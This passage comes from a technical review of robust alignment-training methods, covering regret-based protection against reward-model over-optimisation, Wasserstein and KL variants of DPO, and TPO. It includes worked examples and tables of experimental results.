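The worst-case-value policy always gives equal probability to some number of top responses, whereas the regret policy still favours the best of them. As δ grows, both approach a uniform distribution.

The rule has an exception when the gaps between the top score and the scores above the threshold would add up to more than δ. The threshold then stops falling, because spreading probability to poor responses lowers the proxy reward. Any leftover probability goes to the top response. With scores of (10, 0, 0) and δ = 12, for example, the best policy always gives the first response. A language model has far more bad responses than good ones, so δ would have to be very large before this policy started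 to produce gibberish.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the worst-case-value policy. But in that case, always giving the top-ranked response is even better, so no protection is needed. The following table shows the true reward of each policy in the example with δ = 2, for three possible true reward vectors.

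| True rewards | Always the top response | Regret policy | Worst-case-value policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0), the proxy is right | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| (5, 2, 0), the top response is underrated | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| (1, 2, 0), the top response is overrated | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Only the last row resembles over-optimisation, and the worst-case-value policy does best there. The regret policy protects somewhat less in that case but loses less in the other two. The better choice depends on whether developers worry more about a harmful answer or a missed improvement.

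Guarantees for worst-case value and for regret also differ on responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its errors may be large. The worst-case value guarantee gets weaker as a policy gives such responses more often. The regret guarantee depends on the difference between how often the policy and its plausible competitors give them. If a response makes up 1% of the training data, and two policies give it 40% and 41% of the time, the ratio to its training share is about 41 for worst-case value but 1 for regret. The regret guarantee isn't always tighter. If one policy never gives the response and a plausible competitor gives it 40% of the time, the first policy's own ratio is 0, but the ratio for regret is 40.

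### Similar responses get no special treatment

The ground cost here compares score vectors and does not depend on how similar two responses are, so the set differs from the Lipschitz set that a W1 penalty on the policy guards against. In the earlier example with "cat", "kitten" and "table", the proxy overrates "table" by 16 points, which puts the score vectors 16 apart. If the error were on "kitten" instead, they would still be 16 apart, but the Lipschitz constant would rise from 1.6 to 16.

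The two sets also treat a constant error differently. Overrating every response by one point is harmless, and the error's Lipschitz constant is zero, but with a million possible responses the score vectors are a million apart.

The regret method also does not use the reference policy. Suppose developers choose δ = 16 in the same example, just enough to include the true reward. The proxy scores are 0, 0.5 and 8, so water-filling gives "table" about 66% of the probability, "kitten" 19% and "cat" 16%. This policy's true reward is −5.16, far below the reference's −0.75. The method's guarantee still holds, since the actual regret of 5.66 is below the worst case of 8.16. But a W1 penalty strong enough to cover the same error would have left the policy at the reference.

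Developers could combine the approaches by minimising worst-case regret among policies that stay close to the reference. Wang, Liu and Blanchet analyse this restricted set of policies, with KL divergence as their main example of the distance, and their argument would also work with a Wasserstein distance. Their training method doesn't include the restriction.

### The reward bonus

A language model has too many responses to compute the water-filling policy, so Wang, Liu and Blanchet change the reward and then train with GRPO as usual. Minimising the worst-case regret is the same as maximising

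average proxy reward − max over i of ( r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ )

The gradient of the second term adds a bonus of δ to the reward of the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. Training therefore encourages a high-scoring but rare response.

The response that deserves the bonus may not be among those sampled. Wang, Liu and Blanchet therefore replace the maximum with a smooth version that divides the bonus among responses, in proportion to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ), where a lower temperature τ concentrates it on fewer responses. They estimate each share from the G responses that GRPO samples for a prompt. Let pₖ be the probability of response k divided by the total probability of the group. Their formula simplifies to

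bonus of response k = δG · aₖ / Σ ( aⱼ / pⱼ ), with aₖ = exp( (r̂ₖ − δpₖ)/τ )

The δ in this formula is a rescaled version for a group of G responses.

For three sampled responses with scores of 3, 2 and 0 and group shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, setting δ = 7.5 and τ = 2 gives bonuses of 0.19, 1.63 and 0.60. Adding these to the scores gives training rewards of 3.19, 3.63 and 0.60. The second response now has a higher reward than the first, which the policy already gives often.

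Real responses may not have group shares as even as the fairly even ones in this example. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the probabilities of two 128-token responses can easily differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. The least likely response then dominates the sum in the formula and makes every bonus tiny. With G = 16, δ = 40, τ = 2 and scores that vary by four points, no bonus would exceed about 0.00001 points. If the code uses the formula as printed, the method could be almost identical to ordinary GRPO. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would avoid the problem but change the method. Anyone who repeats the experiment should record the size of the bonuses.

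Wang, Liu and Blanchet also prove that the smoothing changes the objective by at most τ · log n, where n is the number of possible responses, but this bound is too loose to be useful here. With 128 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, log n is about 1,500, so for τ = 2 the bound is about 3,000 points, while the rewards in their experiment changed by one to three points.

They also tested a "hard" version, which gives the entire bonus to one sampled response. With δ = 40 and G = 16, the bonus is so much larger than the differences between scores that, after GRPO's normalisation, the chosen response gets an advantage of nearly 4 and the others get about −0.3 on average. The hard version therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate one good response from each group.

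### Choosing δ

Wang, Liu and Blanchet suggest using a pilot study to find a starting value for δ. Developers sample responses from the initial policy, score them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and take the total absolute difference between the two sets of scores. The two models need to score on the same scale, or δ will partly measure the difference in scale. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt beforehand would help, since a constant difference is harmless.

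A pilot study covers only the initial policy's responses, and the proxy's errors may grow as the policy moves away from them. The proposed budget therefore increases during training:

δ = δ₀ + α · KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality motivates this form because its bound on the error grows with KL. Neither the inequality nor the pilot study gives the value of α, so developers have to tune it. In the experiment, the growing budget was 10 times a recent average of the KL divergence, with no starting value δ₀. Training therefore began as ordinary GRPO and added more protection as the policy moved.

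Another result in the paper suggests an easier way to interpret δ. If developers believe that no score is wrong by more than c, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is the same as for a total error of δ = 2c. In the example above, δ = 2 corresponds to scores that may each be wrong by one point, and δ = 8 to scores that may each be wrong by four. The limit on each score doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, whereas the total error tends to grow with it.

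### The experiment

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the prompts came from HH-RLHF. A separate, larger reward model acted as the judge. Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained the proxy on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the judge, and the two then agreed on 85.7% of new pairs. They trained each policy for 300 updates with five random seeds and regularly scored its responses to 512 held-out prompts. The reported rewards are improvements over the initial policy.

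| Method | Peak judged reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Five reward models, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

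The regret method reached the highest judged reward, with a lower proxy reward than GRPO. The worst-case value method did much worse than using no protection, which supports the argument that it is too pessimistic. Two other published methods against over-optimisation, BSPO and InfoRM, reached 0.96 and 0.87.

The hard version did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so minimising regret does not always help. In a separate comparison of four versions, sharing the bonus and letting δ grow each improved the results. Wang, Liu and Blanchet used the judge to tune α and τ for the winning version, trying 20 combinations. They describe no comparable search for the other methods, so some of the 0.16-point lead over GRPO may come from tuning. The chosen α of 10 was the largest they tried.

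No method in the comparison used a KL penalty, the standard protection, or a Wasserstein penalty on the policy, so the results can't show whether it is better to limit the reward error or the policy's movement. The judge is also a learned model with its own errors, and the proxy learned from the judge's labels.

The benefit also depended on the proxy's quality. A weaker proxy, which agreed with the judge on 73.6% of pairs, led to more over-optimisation, and the regret method could help more. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2%, all methods gave similar results.

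### Wasserstein DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so Xu and colleagues place the uncertainty set around the preference data. They address a different problem, in which the people who supply the training comparisons may not share the preferences of the people who later use the model. Preferences can differ by region and age group, and they can change over time.

Each data point z consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. For each data point, DPO calculates a margin m, equal to β times how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Its loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as the margin grows. Wasserstein DPO minimises the highest average loss over all data distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data.

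The dual formula for a capped policy applies here too, with the data in place of the reference policy and the loss in place of the proxy reward. For each comparison z, it requires a search for the comparison with the highest loss after subtracting the price of moving there. Searching over all possible comparisons is impractical, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation for W2 and small ρ:

DPO loss + ρ · √( average squared length of the loss gradient with respect to z )

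This is because, over short distances, the adversary does best by moving every comparison in the direction that raises its loss fastest, and moving it farther where the loss is steeper. If two comparisons have gradients of length 1 and 7, the root mean square of the lengths is 5, so ρ = 0.01 adds 0.05 to the loss.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so it can't be differentiated directly, and Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings instead. They also drop the square root from the penalty, because averages over the small batches on each processor are noisy. They justify this by treating the new penalty as an upper bound on the original, but that holds only when the average squared length of the gradient exceeds 1. Below 1, the new penalty is weaker than the original.

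A more serious limitation is that the gradient covers only the text of the comparison. The label is binary, so it can't change gradually, and the penalty doesn't account for users who prefer the other response, even though the method is meant to handle such users. The penalty does protect against small changes in wording.

The penalty can also make the policy more confident in a preference that future users may not share. By the chain rule, the length of the loss gradient is the length of the margin's gradient multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by making the margin less sensitive to wording or by making it larger, which raises the policy's confidence.

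### How much data the guarantee needs

Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons n grows, the learned parameters approach the optimal parameters for the exact robust objective. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant for the prompt. It also assumes that the data cover every direction in which the features can differ.

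The proof shows that the robust loss measured on n samples differs from its true value by an amount proportional to n^(−1/2). Because the loss curves upwards around its minimum, this difference limits the squared error in the parameters, so the error itself is proportional to n^(−1/4). For ordinary DPO, the error shrinks faster, as n^(−1/2).

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for Wasserstein DPO and 4 times as many for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap. The constants are also large enough that, with β = 0.1, parameter vectors no longer than 1 and a coverage constant of 0.01, the bound for Wasserstein DPO is uninformative at 95% confidence until there are about 2.7 billion comparisons. The guarantee shows that the method converges, but it doesn't help developers decide how much data to collect.

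### Results with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences for text that expresses fear, with a small weight on anger. They then tested it on preferences that gave anger increasing weight. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training preferences and got much worse as the difference grew. Wasserstein DPO stayed stable, as did KL-DPO, which uses a KL divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance.

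KL-DPO is simpler because it only changes the weights of the existing comparisons. Each comparison's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so training concentrates on the comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong. KL-DPO can't account for comparisons missing from the data, whereas a Wasserstein set can in principle include them.

In a larger test, Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences based on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, that a reward model had scored. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five qualities tested, including three that were not in the training preferences.

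They also ran general ability tests, which measure whether robust training damages a model's skills more than they measure robustness to new preferences. The results for a 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Test | DPO (%) | Wasserstein DPO (%) | KL-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 55 | 62 | 74 |
| Hard maths problems (MATH) | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 45 | 45 | 46 |
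| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 36 | 36 | 35 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 30 | 30 | 32 |

KL-DPO did better than the Wasserstein version on five of the six tests. Xu and colleagues could train an 8-billion-parameter model only with KL-DPO, because the Wasserstein penalty requires a second gradient computation at every step.

### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

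*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) splits the uncertainty into three parts, each with its own radius. The mix of user groups may change, the prompts within a group may change, and users may disagree with the labels.

For labels, the ground cost is 1 between "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". A radius of ρ then allows users to reverse up to a share ρ of the labels. Reversing a label changes the loss from log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to log(1 + eᵐ), an increase of exactly m. The adversary reverses labels only when this raises the loss, so the worst-case loss is

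log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρ · max(m, 0)

Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss on a comparison by increasing the margin. With the new term, the loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. At that margin, the policy assigns probability 1 − ρ to the labelled preference being correct. If ρ is 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero and the loss favours neither response.

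This radius is much easier to choose than one measured in embedding distances. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate ρ, they disagree on a share 2ρ(1 − ρ) of comparisons. A disagreement rate of 25% would imply ρ ≈ 0.15 and a best margin of about 1.8. Developers may want a larger ρ if they expect future users to differ from the annotators.

A finite margin also discourages the policy from moving too far. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, raising the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by more than about 29 nats no longer lowers the loss. This restriction is loose and, like KL, applies to probability ratios instead of distances.

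The ground cost between any two different groups is 1. Suppose 90% of the data comes from a group with an average loss of 0.3 and 10% from one with a loss of 0.8. A radius of 0.2 lets the adversary change the shares to 70% and 30%, which raises the average loss from 0.35 to 0.45. Training then gives more weight to the second group.

The adversary may shift a prompt's embedding but not the two responses, and the distance is half the squared length of the shift. Jian and Yang find a damaging shift by taking several gradient steps that raise the loss, then update the group weights, and finally train the policy on the altered prompts. Their convergence guarantee has the same n^(−1/4) rate as Wasserstein DPO's, up to logarithmic factors, but n is now the size of the smallest group, so one small group limits the guarantee for the whole method.

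### The total-variation alternative

The group and label parts of TPO are total-variation sets because every move in them has a transport cost of 1. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) use total variation for the whole data distribution, in robust versions of both DPO and standard reward training. According to Xu and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues' theory guarantees that optimising the loss converges, but does not cover how quickly the learned parameters approach the best ones as the data grows.

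The worst case under total variation is easy to find. If the adversary can use only comparisons from the dataset, it moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. Suppose four comparisons have equal weight and losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, for an average of 0.65. With ρ = 0.25, the adversary moves all of the first comparison's weight to the last, and the average rises to 1.125.

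Under W1, the result depends on how far apart the comparisons are. If any two comparisons are 4 apart, a radius of 0.25 allows only a sixteenth of the data to move, and the worst-case average is 0.77. A total-variation set suits developers who think any type of comparison could become more common. A Wasserstein set is better if future comparisons will resemble the existing ones, but it needs a distance that reflects what users care about, and distances between text embeddings often don't.

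### Testing each kind of shift

Jian and Yang tested DPO, Wasserstein DPO and TPO on an emotion dataset with each kind of shift. They changed the shares of six groups of similar texts, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, or changed the reward that determined the preferences. The table shows how often each trained model preferred the right response.

| Shift at test time | Qwen 0.5B: DPO (%) | Qwen 0.5B: Wasserstein DPO (%) | Qwen 0.5B: TPO (%) | Llama 1B: DPO (%) | Llama 1B: Wasserstein DPO (%) |
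|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Group shares | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| Prompt wording | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

Wasserstein DPO helped the Qwen model under every shift but did not improve the Llama model's average accuracy under any. For both models, it did best relative to DPO when only the prompt wording changed. This fits the earlier point that its penalty guards against changes in wording, not preferences. TPO had the highest average accuracy in every row for both models.

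The three parts of TPO did not each protect against the kind of shift it was designed for. When preferences changed, the label part alone raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 0.4 points over DPO, whereas the prompt part alone raised it by 2.1. Small shifts of the prompt embeddings may simply be a good general way to prevent overfitting.

Jian and Yang tested the label part more directly by reversing some labels in the training data. When they chose the labels at random, a method designed for random errors did best, and TPO generally beat DPO. When they reversed the labels of the comparisons with the largest differences in reward, TPO did best at the higher rates of reversal. A limit on the margin should help there because it stops the policy from becoming very confident in a wrong label.

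On Xu and colleagues' general ability tests, TPO mainly improved instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% on this with DPO, 77.6% with TPO minus the label part, and 79.6% with TPO at a label radius of 0.005. Most of the other scores changed by less than a point.

These tests also suggest that DPO was a weak baseline in the earlier paper. For the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Xu and colleagues reported 62% on instruction following and 3% on maths after DPO, while Jian and Yang reported 75.4% and 19.5%. KL-DPO's best scores in the earlier paper were 75% and 24%. The two teams used different training data, but most of KL-DPO's apparent gain could come from avoiding damage that a better DPO run would also avoid.
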